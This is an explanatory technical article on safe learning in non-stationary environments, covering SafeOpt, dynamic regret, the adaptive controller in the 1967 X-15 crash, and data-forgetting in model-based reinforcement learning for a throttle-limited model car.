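# Safe learning in changing environments: how a system can keep adapting when its objective and its limits shift

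## Why a safe choice can become unsafe

Safe learning is the part of machine learning and control engineering that deals with systems that improve by trial and error while in use but must stay within limits. Such a system might try different electrode placements for a patient with a spinal injury, or different tuning constants for a drone's flight controller. A bad trial can hurt someone or wreck the machine, so the usual approach is to let the system try only settings that its earlier data show to be safe. This works as long as those data still describe the system. But machines wear, loads and weather vary, and people change what they want. Observations from before such a change are stale data, and a learner that relies on them can keep choosing a setting that is no longer safe.

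In the simplest version of the problem, a learner repeatedly picks a setting and receives two noisy numbers: a reward, which it tries to make as large as possible, and a safety reading, which shows how far the setting lies inside or outside a limit. Because repeated readings of the same setting differ slightly, a single reading just inside the limit is weak evidence that the setting is safe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) formulates the changing version as a search, at each time t, for the setting x that maximizes the objective function f(x, t) subject to the safety constraint c(x, t) ≥ 0. The learner knows neither function in advance, and there may be several constraints at once. Because f and c depend on t, the environment is non-stationary, and an old reading is generally a less reliable guide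 than a recent one.

### What can change, and how quickly

The objective, the constraints, or the way the system responds to a setting can change. A delivery firm that starts to value punctuality over saving fuel has changed its objective. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) illustrates the problem with constraints using a self-driving car with a fixed limit of 40 miles per hour, which engineers chose to suit the test environment. That limit can be dangerously low on a highway with faster traffic, and far too high off the road or in snow.

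Changes in the system's response are the easiest to miss. When a car's brakes wear, the required stopping distance stays the same, but the car can no longer stop within it from a speed that used to be safe. In the notation above, c has changed even though the written limit has not. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) gives wear and changes in operation as the usual causes.

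The timing of a change matters as much as its origin. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) sorts changes in data streams by speed. A sudden change happens at one moment, as when equipment fails. In a gradual change, the old and new patterns coexist for a while as the new one takes over. An incremental change moves through intermediate states with no clear boundary, as when the climate shifts, though some researchers call this gradual too. A recurring change brings back an old pattern, as holiday shopping does every year. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of deployed models, simulates recurring change by switching between two states every 1,000 steps.

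These patterns call for different treatment of old data. After a sudden change, all earlier data may be misleading. During a gradual change, readings become slightly less reliable as they age, with no clear cutoff between good and bad data. If earlier conditions return, a learner that deleted its old data will have lost information it needs again.

### Regret and the variation budget

Ordinary regret compares a learner's total reward with that of the best single choice in hindsight, so it is a poor measure when the best choice changes. Suppose setting A gives a reward of 1 per round for fifty rounds and then 0 for the next fifty, while setting B does the reverse. A learner that uses A for all hundred rounds gets a total of 50. No fixed choice gets more, so its ordinary regret is zero. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best choice in each round. Those choices would have totaled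 100, so its dynamic regret is 50. If there are safety constraints, the comparison should include only choices that satisfy them in that round.

No learner can keep dynamic regret low if the world may change without restriction, so the theory needs some measure of how much it changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, study a gambler who chooses repeatedly among K slot machines whose average payouts change over time. They take the largest change in any machine's average payout from each round to the next and add these changes up over the run. The variation budget V is an upper limit on that sum, but it doesn't restrict when the changes happen. With a budget of 3, the payouts could drift slowly over the whole run or make all their changes in the first third.

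When choices have lasting consequences, a single total for the amount of change may not be enough. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate budgets for changes in reward and changes in the system's response, whereas the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds both into a single distance between successive versions of the problem. *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* (2024) tracks how far the best choice moves and, separately, how much the constraints change. These measures can differ sharply. If every option's reward falls by the same amount, the change uses up some of the variation budget even though the best choice stays the same.

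### How much to remember

A small calculation shows what a learner is up against. Suppose it wants the present value of a quantity that drifts by 0.01 per step, and its readings have noise with a standard deviation of 1. It averages the last n readings, its window, and ignores everything older. The noise partly cancels, which leaves a variance of 1/n. But the readings are on average about n/2 steps old, and the quantity has moved 0.01 in each of those steps, so the average lags behind the truth by about 0.005n. The expected squared error is roughly

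(0.005n)² + 1/n

and it is smallest near n = 27, where the typical error is about 0.24. For noise σ and drift d per step, the best n is the cube root of 2σ²/d². Drift eight times as fast therefore cuts the best window to a quarter, about 7 readings, and doubles the typical error.

Suppose the learner now keeps n = 1,000 readings. The standard error it calculates is 0.03, and the lag is about 5. If the quantity is a safety margin that has been falling steadily and now stands at −1, the learner estimates it at about +4 ± 0.06, which is wrong by more than 150 standard errors. More readings of the same kind would shrink the calculated standard error but increase the actual error. Estimating the noise from the scatter of the readings hardly helps. The drift inflates the scatter to about 3, which gives a standard error of 0.1, still far smaller than the actual error of 5.

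*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) presents exponential fading as an alternative to a window. In exponential fading, every new reading shrinks the weight of all older ones by a constant factor. Under steady drift, a fading factor of about 0.93 gives the same noise and the same constant lag as a window of 27 readings, so neither method is better. After a jump, the window is free of old readings within 27 steps, while the faded average still gives them about 14 percent of the weight at that point. However, fading doesn't need to store past readings, and its estimate moves smoothly, whereas a window's estimate can change abruptly when an unusual batch drops out.

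Besbes and colleagues describe the same tension as one between the need to "remember" and the need to "forget", and they prove how much loss it makes unavoidable. They divide a run of T rounds into batches of length B. In each batch one machine, drawn afresh at random, pays slightly more than the others. If its advantage is only about 1/√B, no strategy can reliably find it before the batch ends, so the gambler loses about 1/√B per round. The variation budget limits how short the batches can be, because every new draw uses up some of it. With the shortest batches the budget allows, B grows as (T/V)^(2/3) and the total loss is of order (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With unchanging payouts the loss can be as low as order √T. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving constants aside, the loss rises from 100 to about 460 when payouts change. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the total loss, and the average loss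 per round does not shrink toward zero.

The best window in the averaging example follows the same 2/3 power law, with d in place of V/T. The law is the same because in both cases, by the time a learner has enough readings to be sure, the first ones are out of date.

### Limits that always hold and limits that hold on average

Besides losing reward, a system can violate its constraints, and there are several ways to measure the violation. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) distinguishes three. Hard violation is the sum of all overshoots, with no offset for rounds spent inside the limit. Terminal violation is the final balance after those rounds are offset against the overshoots. Budget violation is the largest net overspend over any run of consecutive rounds, which is also the size of battery needed to cover it. If a system alternates between one unit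 under its limit and one unit over, then after T rounds its terminal violation is 0, its budget violation is 1, and its hard violation is T/2.

Whether a limit should apply to a total or to every step depends on the harm from exceeding it. High energy use can be offset later in the day, but Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that exceeding a robot's torque limit even once can do irreversible damage. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list seven common ways to write a limit, from the loosest, which apply to an expected total, to the strictest, which apply at every step with probability 1. One of the strictest lets the threshold vary with time, as a speed limit does along a road.

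A limit on average damage still allows some runs to go far above it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem with two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If damage may never exceed 5, the best plan is to go left five times and then right. If damage may not exceed 5 on average, an optimal plan is to go left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both plans earn 5 on average, but under the random plan about a third of runs end with more than 5 units of damage, and about one in forty with 20 or more.

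Hard limits are also much more difficult to keep when the readings are noisy, as Aggarwal proves with two cases. In both, the learner wants to push a setting as high as it can. In the first, the limit stays at 1/2 and the meter errs by a fixed amount, up or down at random. In the second, the meter is perfect and the limit itself jumps by that amount, up or down at random. The readings are identical, so the learner cannot tell the noisy meter from the moving limit, however long it watches. If it chooses a setting near 1/2, it breaks the limit about half the time in the second case, but if it stays low enough to avoid that, it loses reward in the first. As a result, when nothing is known in advance about the distribution of the noise, no algorithm can keep both regret and hard violation growing more slowly than the number of rounds. Aggarwal's algorithm can still hold budget violation close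 to order √T over T rounds, with regret of order √T measured against the best fixed choice that is always within the limits.

So far each round has been independent, but a choice often also affects the situation in which the next one is made, as when steering a car. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, and one or more costs with a limit on each. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that maximizes the expected total reward while keeping every expected total cost within its limit. In the textbook version, all the components of the model are fixed. Tomashevskiy reviews methods that drop this assumption and finds that all but two offer only soft guarantees, which allow some violation of the limits.

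### Gaussian processes

A learner has to predict the values at settings it hasn't tried from the readings it has, and it needs a measure of how reliable those predictions are. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that provides both. It uses a rule called the kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two settings are correlated, usually more strongly the closer the settings are. Given some readings, the model returns a best guess and a standard deviation for every setting. The guess follows the readings and the standard deviation is small near tested settings, while far from all of them the guess returns to its starting value and the standard deviation stays large. A confidence bound is the guess plus or minus some multiple of the standard deviation.

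The standard deviation depends on where the learner has measured, the kernel and the noise level, but not on the values of the readings. This matters a great deal once things change, because a reading that contradicts the previous hundred moves the best guess a little but has the same effect on the stated uncertainty as an expected reading. With a single setting, a noise variance of 1 and a starting variance of 1, the variance after n readings is 1/(n + 1). This is the averaging example with a window that never drops a reading.

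### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, the best-known safe search method, which is built on this model. In this version, one unknown function serves as both reward and safety reading. The learner looks for the function's highest point and must never try a setting where the function is below a threshold h. The user supplies a seed set of settings already known to be safe and a number L that caps how steeply the function can change between settings. Each round then runs as follows.

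1. The Gaussian process gives every setting a lower and an upper confidence bound. SafeOpt intersects the new range with all earlier ranges for that setting, so that the range can only narrow.
2. The safe set grows. A new setting joins if some setting already in the set has a lower bound so high that, even with the steepest fall L allows, the function would still be at or above h at the new one. With h = 2 and L = 1 per unit of distance, a setting with a lower bound of 4 certifies everything within 2 units of it.
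3. Within the safe set, SafeOpt marks the possible best choices, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
4. It also marks the possible extensions. These are the settings that would certify at least one new neighbour if their true value turned out to be as high as their upper bound.
5. It tries whichever marked setting has the widest range, records the reading, and starts again.

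The fourth step is needed because the best setting may lie outside the current safe set, and reaching it may require trying mediocre settings first. A simpler rule, which always picks the safe setting with the highest upper bound, skips mediocre settings near the edge of the safe set and can get stuck. In simulations on 100 random functions, Sui and colleagues found that SafeOpt ended closer to the best reachable value on average than this rule did.

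If the smoothness assumptions hold, then with a probability the user chooses, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe, and after enough rounds it finds one within a small tolerance of the best it can safely reach. There may be better settings that it cannot reach without crossing an unsafe region. Sui and colleagues also tested the method on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where the threshold was a minimum muscle response, and on a file of movie ratings. An ordinary search method without safety rules soon violated the threshold in both tests. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable settings in the spinal data and very rarely made an unsafe recommendation on the movie ratings. These are good results, but they apply to a function that does not change over time, as with the movie ratings, which stayed the same from one round to the next.

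### Where SafeOpt needs yesterday's safety to last

The method assumes a fixed function in two of its steps and again in its underlying model. In the first step, intersecting the ranges means that a lower bound can rise but never fall, so once the data have put a setting at 4 or better, no later reading can lower that figure. If the function drops so far that the new range no longer overlaps the old one, the intersection is empty and the method has no bound to work with. In the second step, the safe set can gain members but never lose any. Sui and colleagues list this as a property of the method, and it is sensible for a fixed function because facts about a fixed function don't change.

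A later variant, from *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), drops the slope cap L and counts a setting as safe when its own lower bound is above the threshold. In the form that Holzapfel and colleagues use, the learner recomputes the safe set from the current bounds each round, so the set can shrink. However, the Gaussian process still gives old and new readings equal weight, and that alone is enough to cause harm. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a learner has taken 100 readings of one setting at a true value of 2, with the noise and starting variance used above. The true value then drops to −1. If the learner keeps using the setting, and its lower bound is two standard deviations below the best guess, it takes about 168 more readings, each of which breaks the limit, before the bound falls below 0.

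Holzapfel and colleagues observe that all SafeOpt methods assume safe decisions remain safe. Li and colleagues, who compared SafeOpt with a time-aware replacement on synthetic data, warn that carrying a safe set over from one step to the next can lead to unsafe decisions. Holzapfel and colleagues saw this happen on real quadcopters.

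## The X-15 accident of 1967: an adaptive controller in flight

Controllers that adjust themselves in operation are much older than SafeOpt. The US Air Force began studying them for aircraft in 1956. One of them, Honeywell's MH-96, flew on the third X-15 rocket plane from December 1961. On 15 November 1967 that aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Air Force Major Michael J. Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

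The X-15 was hard for any fixed controller to handle because its response to the controls changed enormously within minutes. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, its rocket could carry it above almost all of the atmosphere, and it then glided back to a landing, all in about 12 minutes. It steered mainly with its tail surfaces, whose effect depends on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), this pressure ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A tail movement that does nothing at the top of the flight can therefore turn the aircraft sharply on the way down. The MH-96 adaptive controller was there to handle this expected change.

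### How the MH-96 set its gains

When the pilot moved the stick, the MH-96 calculated how fast a well-behaved aircraft would rotate in response. It compared this rate with the actual one and moved the tail in proportion to the difference. The constant of proportionality is called the gain.

A high gain makes the aircraft respond in nearly the same way across flight conditions. In a simplified loop with gain K and tail effectiveness E, the aircraft reaches KE/(1 + KE) of the rotation rate the pilot requests. If KE is 20, the aircraft reaches 95 percent of that rate, and it still reaches 91 percent if thinner air halves E. If KE is only 1, the same thinning cuts the response from 50 percent to 33 percent.

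But the tail takes time to move, so each correction arrives late. If the corrections are too strong, they overshoot and the aircraft starts to oscillate. The highest gain that avoids this is the critical gain. It falls as the air thickens because the tail becomes more effective. If the tail becomes ten times as effective, the gain has to drop to roughly a tenth.

The MH-96 found the critical gain without measuring the air at all. It raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, and then kept this small, self-sustaining oscillation, known as a limit cycle, below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the signal behind the rule as

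y = |filtered controller output| − k

The filter passes only the frequencies at which instability should appear, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when it is negative.

This worked well for years. Pilots rated the MH-96 about the same in dense air as the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s, and better in thin air. Its advantage was clearest on re-entry, when it damped out most of the aircraft's swings before the air pressure built up. On the ground, NASA's engineers simulated an X-15 too unstable for any pilot to fly unaided, and it handled acceptably with the MH-96 near its critical gain.

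### When the oscillation was a poor guide

The size of an oscillation is only indirect evidence of how close a loop is to instability, and NASA's 1971 report documents errors in both directions. Stick movements, turbulence, structural vibration and electrical noise could all be mistaken for a limit cycle and lower the gain unnecessarily. This caused a further problem in thin air, where the X-15 steered with small rocket jets. The MH-96 switched the jets on according to the value of the gain, so a sharp stick movement could briefly switch them off. The engineers fixed that by filtering out slow, large stick signals and changing the switching logic. Electrical noise remained a problem, and it once degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched from automatic control of the jets to firing them by hand.

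The more dangerous error was a gain that was too high with no oscillation to reveal it. One cause was slack in the mechanical linkages. At high altitude the gain climbed to its maximum. On the way down the tail became effective enough to make that gain unstable, but the slack absorbed small movements before they reached the tail, so no oscillation started and the gain stayed up. A larger disturbance then took up the slack and closed the loop, with the gain already above critical. In the ground simulator this shook the pilot's stick hard. The engineers slowed the servos and made the gain fall faster once shaking began. These changes largely stopped the shaking, but flight data still show the gain dropping late on re-entry.

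Saturation was the other cause. A large or rapid stick command could push the electronic signals to their maximum, where they could not carry the small, fast ripple that the gain changer relied on. The gain therefore rose past critical and the loop became unstable. The oscillation grew until the actuators were moving the tail at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and from then on it sustained itself. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so if pitch used all their available movement, they could not also control roll. NASA counts two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

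### The flight of 15 November 1967

The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), which gives a timeline to the second. The altitude at loss of control comes from *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014). Later altitudes come from Dydek and colleagues, who took them from a NASA history of the program.

| Time | Altitude (feet) | Event |
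|---|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | 45,000 | The B-52 releases the X-15 |
| 10:31:07 | about 90,000 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system until 10:33:53 |
| 10:31:28 | | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | | A planned wing-rocking maneuver goes too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 10:32:51 | about 261,000 | Ground control tells Adams he is at the top of the flight |
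| 10:33:05 | | Adams switches to manual control of the jets |
| 10:34:01 | 230,000 at loss of control | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | 118,000 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle and drives the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | about 65,000 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical fault came first and was unrelated to adaptation. The motor was a commercial part that had flown only at lower altitudes. Nobody had tested it in thin air, where its high voltage caused arcing. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the fault set off the accident and, while it lasted, left Adams without reliable control.

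The displays made things worse. The attitude indicator had a normal mode and a rarely used precision mode, and nothing showed which was active. NASA's *2014 NESC Technical Update* (2014) names this as a primary contributing factor. After Adams took manual control of the jets, his inputs fitted the normal mode, although the instrument was in precision mode. If he misread it, he was steering by the wrong quantity. Meanwhile ground control had erratic data on its screens and kept telling him that he looked "real good". Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been saved if the controllers had called it off.

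Disorientation is harder to establish. The accident board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues consider vertigo's role speculative and find no evidence that it affected Adams during the climb or the experimental maneuvers, which leaves open whether it affected him later.

The MH-96 played a part at two points. Barshi and colleagues write that its design allowed a failure in the adaptive system to interfere with the pilot's control, and they describe the jets as intermittent during the wing-rocking maneuver. Electrical noise lowering the gain would explain this, since the gain also switched the jets. The controller's role is much clearer after the spin. The limit cycle began seven seconds after Adams recovered from the spin. NASA's 1971 report attributes it to the saturation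 problem and says that the loss of damping let the aircraft's swings continue until they exceeded its structural limits. Barshi and colleagues blame the loads from the oscillating tail surfaces themselves. They write that the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. Even then, he would have had to pull out of an inverted dive at nearly five times the speed of sound.

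### Flying the X-15 again in simulation

Dydek and colleagues asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have coped. They built a simulation of the X-15 from flight, wind-tunnel and theoretical data, reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions, and replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller. To represent the electrical fault, they cut the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80 percent at 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft then drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the flight and went into a spin, and the MH-96 began to oscillate. Unlike in the real flight, the wing-rocking stayed within bounds and the aircraft never recovered from the spin.

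The replacement design combines a conventional controller, tuned at ten points along the planned flight, with a correction that it adjusts in flight to reduce the error e, the difference between the aircraft's motion and that of a reference model. When a tail surface reaches its limit, part of the error arises only because the surface can move no further, and a simple learner would respond by commanding more movement. The new design calculates this part, e_Δ, and learns only from the remainder, e − e_Δ. It also caps the size of the correction. With the same fault, which limited the right surface to 6 degrees of movement each way instead of 30, it completed the flight almost as well as with no fault.

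The stability proof assumes that the designer knows how far each surface can move, that the fault may weaken a surface but does not reverse its effect, and that the aircraft is approximately linear around its planned path. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), a follow-up by the same three researchers, keeps this approach of tuning along the path and allowing for saturation.

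Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller. That goes well beyond the evidence. The simulated fault is permanent and affects one tail surface. In the real flight, the disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin, and Barshi and colleagues' timeline includes no such loss of a surface. The new controller also needs to know the angles at which the air meets the aircraft, and the X-15's readings of those angles were unreliable at high altitude. The description of the simulation gives a limit on how far the tail can move but none on how fast, and it was the limit on speed that kept the real oscillation going. The simulation does show that a sudden, lopsided loss of control can make the MH-96's rule fail, and that a design which allows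 for saturation can withstand the same loss in the same model.

NASA's review relied partly on describing functions, an older pencil-and-paper method that approximates a nonlinear part by its response to a steady oscillation. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, said in the NASA update that designers using simulation alone might have missed the limit cycle.

Later simulations support the emphasis on saturation. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) builds limits on how far and how fast the controls can move into the controller. *Flight Envelope Protection for a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Using Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2026) compares controllers under tight control limits. A common adaptive design overshoots its target and becomes unstable, while one that allows for saturation stays stable and reaches the target. A controller with no adaptation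 falls slightly short of the target but stays stable, so adaptation that doesn't allow for saturation can be worse than none when the limits are tight.

### Flight tests since

In 2013 NASA tested an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. The controller uses ideas from the MH-96 but is built around a fixed design. It responds more strongly when the vehicle strays too far from its commanded path, and less strongly when it detects unwanted frequencies.

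*L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a tougher trial of a NASA system called Learn-to-Fly, which updates its model of the aircraft during flight. On the third flight, engineers used feedback to destabilize a remotely piloted aircraft in roll. They wanted disturbances to double every 0.5 seconds but achieved only neutral stability, in which disturbances neither grow nor die away. They switched the feedback on twice under automatic control, and in both cases the aircraft rolled back and forth a few times before navigating as expected. A human pilot also tried twice, with large roll oscillations the first time and better control the second, and reported that the aircraft was hard to fly. The automatic system did well, but its errors were largest at the start, before it had learned the new dynamics, and an aircraft less tolerant of such errors might not have survived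 that stage.

Good adaptation can also hide a problem from the pilot. X-15 pilots missed the usual change in stick force as the aircraft slowed and generally did not notice when electronic components failed, partly because the gain compensated for the failures. Pilots testing a newer adaptive controller also missed the change in stick force and spent more time looking at their instruments, according to *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* (2021).

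### Adapting from an indirect signal

The MH-96 stored no old readings, and its only memory was the current gain, which it revised constantly. It could still carry a gain suited to near-vacuum down into dense air, because it revised the gain according to oscillation, and slack in the linkages could keep an oscillation from starting. Discarding old data quickly therefore doesn't help a controller adapt if the new data don't reflect the change in conditions.

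The rule also raised the gain whenever it detected no oscillation. The absence of a detected oscillation could mean that the gain was safely low, but also that slack had opened the loop or the electronics had saturated. SafeOpt, by contrast, excludes a setting until the data show that it is safe. A gain changer that followed this principle would hold or lower the gain whenever its signal was saturated, because it could not detect an oscillation then. The aircraft would respond more sluggishly just when the pilot needed the strongest response, and the engineers had already modified the MH-96 to stop large stick movements from lowering the gain.

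## A model car that loses throttle: learning only from recent data

The MH-96 stored no data, so it could not build a model of the aircraft. A controller that records what follows each action can learn such a model and plan with it, which usually takes far fewer trials than learning by trial and error alone. But its records can become outdated. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in theory, in simulation and on a radio-controlled car. The car learns to slide into a parking spot at full throttle, and then its maximum throttle falls to a quarter of its original value.

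### How the learner works

The system learns in episodes, such as one attempt at parking. At each step it is in some state, which for the car means its position, orientation and velocities, and it chooses an action, here steering and throttle. The next state is f(state, action) plus random noise. The function f, called the dynamics, is unknown. It stays fixed within an episode but may change between episodes.

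1. The learner drives the system with its current policy and records every state, action and next state.
2. It adds these records to its store and deletes old ones.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to the store, which gives a best guess and a standard deviation for the next state after any action.
4. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.

The bonus steers the system toward states and actions on which the model has little data, because exploring them may lead to a better policy. It comes from *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), whose method never deletes data. With SOMBRL, a similar car learned a parking maneuver in 20 episodes.

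Iten and colleagues add two ways of deleting data. The reset version, R-OMBRL, deletes all stored data every H episodes. The window version, SW-OMBRL, keeps only the latest w episodes. Below, p stands for H or w. With p = 10, a full window holds ten episodes, while the reset version plans with zero to nine.

### Two sources of error

For a fixed system, theory guarantees that the model's error is at most a multiple of its standard deviation, with high probability. When the system drifts, the guarantee needs a second term:

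error ≤ β·s + ξ·D

Here s is the model's standard deviation for the given state and action, and β is the multiplier. β depends on how complex f may be, the noise, the accepted probability of failure, and the maximum information gain γ, which is the most information the stored data could give about f. For a single setting where the noise variance and starting variance are both 1, n readings give γ = ½ ln(n + 1), or about 2.3 for 100 readings. More data raise β slowly but shrink s faster, so the first term falls.

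The second term covers drift. D is the total change in f over the stored episodes, measured in a norm that counts a function's roughness as well as its height, so a change that adds fine detail to f counts for more than a smooth one. The coefficient ξ grows as √(pγ). Keeping more episodes raises the drift term because D covers a longer stretch and ξ is larger.

The model's standard deviation, s, does not account for D, so it keeps shrinking while the drift term grows. A planner that uses only s will be most confident when it has the most stored data, even if most of that data is stale.

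The drift term is a worst-case bound, and often a very loose one. If γ, the noise and the kernel's largest value are all 1, ξ is about 9 with ten episodes stored. If the noise is 0.1 instead, ξ is over 600. Apart from noise, a plain average of ten readings is never off by more than the total change among them. A Gaussian process can do worse than an average because it also predicts settings it hasn't tried. Two readings at neighboring settings, one from before a change and one from after, look like a steep slope, and the model may extend that slope to settings farther away.

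### How long the window should be

From this error bound, Iten and colleagues derive a bound on dynamic regret over N episodes. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the length of an episode, it is

N√(γ³/p) + γp^(3/2)P

where P is the variation budget for the dynamics and γ is the maximum information gain from p episodes. The first term is the cost of learning from few data. The average uncertainty per episode falls roughly as 1/√p, and there are N episodes. The second term is the cost of stale data. Every change in f affects the model for as long as episodes from before the change remain in the store, which is at most p episodes, so the total drift that the learner suffers is at most pP. Multiplying this by ξ, which contributes another √p, gives p^(3/2)P.

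That extra √p comes from the method of proof. *Positioning a Movable Antenna Without CSI* (2026), which uses a window to search for a good antenna position, explains the step. The proof treats the drift errors in the p stored readings as one vector and uses its Euclidean length. If each error is at most D, this length is at most √p·D. Adding the sizes of the errors instead would give p·D, and the regret bound would contain p² in place of p^(3/2).

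The best p is easy to find if γ and the constants are set to 1. The bound is then N/√p + Pp^(3/2). Setting its derivative to zero gives

N/(2p^(3/2)) = (3/2)P√p, so p = √(N/3P)

For N = 1,200 and P = 4, the best window is √100 = 10 episodes.

| p | Cost of few data | Cost of stale data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 849 | 11 | 860 |
| 5 | 537 | 45 | 581 |
| 10 | 379 | 126 | 506 |
| 20 | 268 | 358 | 626 |
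| 40 | 190 | 1,012 | 1,202 |

If a learner can lose at most one unit of reward per episode, even the worst learner would lose only 1,200, so the total bound at p = 40 guarantees nothing. At the best p, the part of the bound due to having few data is always three times the part due to stale data. If the drift is sixteen times as large, the best window is a quarter as long and the bound doubles.

The formula is more useful for seeing the direction of the trade-off than for choosing a window, mainly because γ can be very large. For the popular squared exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth functions, γ grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of readings. The exponent is the number of state and action variables plus one. With three state variables, one action and 2,000 readings, γ is about 25,000 before constants, which is more than the number of readings. Iten and colleagues tuned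 p by hand in their experiments on simulated robots and chose values from 20 to 1,200 episodes.

The formula also requires P, which the learner seldom knows. Setting p near √N avoids the need for P, but the bound then grows in proportion to 1 + P. In the example, p would be about 35 and the bound about 1,020, twice the best value. Other methods choose which data to keep without requiring the drift rate.

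### Why keeping everything fails

A learner that never deletes data has p = N, so the bound becomes √(Nγ³) + γN^(3/2)P, and its second term grows faster than N unless P is zero. This alone proves little, since the actual regret may be far below an upper bound, but the problem also appears in a simple average.

Suppose a quantity changes by 1/n in episode n, so its total change over N episodes is only about ln N. When its current value is ln n, the average of all its past values is about ln n − 1, so the average stays about 1 too low however many episodes pass. If an error of that size reduces reward by a fixed amount per episode, regret grows in proportion to time. An average over the last √N episodes is off by only about 1/(2√N) at the end of the run. This is consistent with Iten and colleagues' regret bound, which grows as N^(3/4) log N, apart from powers of γ, when P grows like log N and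 p is of order √N. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks toward zero.

Drift at a constant rate is worse. The average of all past data falls further behind with each episode, until the learner loses about as much per episode as it can. In *Lower Bounds for Time-Varying Kernelized Bandits*, Cai and Scarlett (2024) prove that with smooth functions and constant drift, no method can bring the average loss down to zero. Besbes and colleagues proved the same for slot machines. Cai and Scarlett's proof covers only single choices, but a single choice is an episode with one step. A window can still keep the loss per episode small when the drift is slow. In the example with N = 1,200 and P = 4, the bound allows a loss of about 0.42 per episode.

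A one-time change is less harmful in the long run because new data gradually outnumber the old, but this can take a long time. After 14 stale episodes, a learner needs 126 new ones before the stale share falls to 10 percent.

### A pendulum, eight simulated robots and a car

All the experiments weaken the system's motors and compare the new methods with SOMBRL, which keeps all past data. The first uses a simulated pendulum, modelled with a Gaussian process as in the theory. From episode 10, the maximum torque falls to half its original value. Averaged over five runs, SOMBRL's regret then rises in a straight line, while the reset and window versions recover.

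Gaussian processes slow down on large datasets because their computation grows with the cube of the number of readings. For the other experiments, Iten and colleagues therefore replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They tried three rates of decay on the pendulum, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner, with five runs each. To calculate regret, they trained a separate learner to convergence at several fixed motor strengths and used its performance to estimate the best possible performance. Both new methods had clearly lower regret than SOMBRL at every rate.

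Another test covered eight simulated systems, including a four-legged robot and a humanoid, again with five runs each. The motors ran at full strength at first, then weakened toward 20 to 30 percent of it. All three methods did about equally well until the weakening began, after which SOMBRL accumulated much more regret than the other two.

In these simulations, the new methods deleted data and also periodically moved the parameters of the neural networks and the policy 20 percent of the way toward fresh random values, which makes it easier for a network to learn something new. SOMBRL did not shift its parameters this way, so some of the new methods' advantage may come from the shifts. Larger shifts hurt performance, especially when applied to the policy just after a reset.

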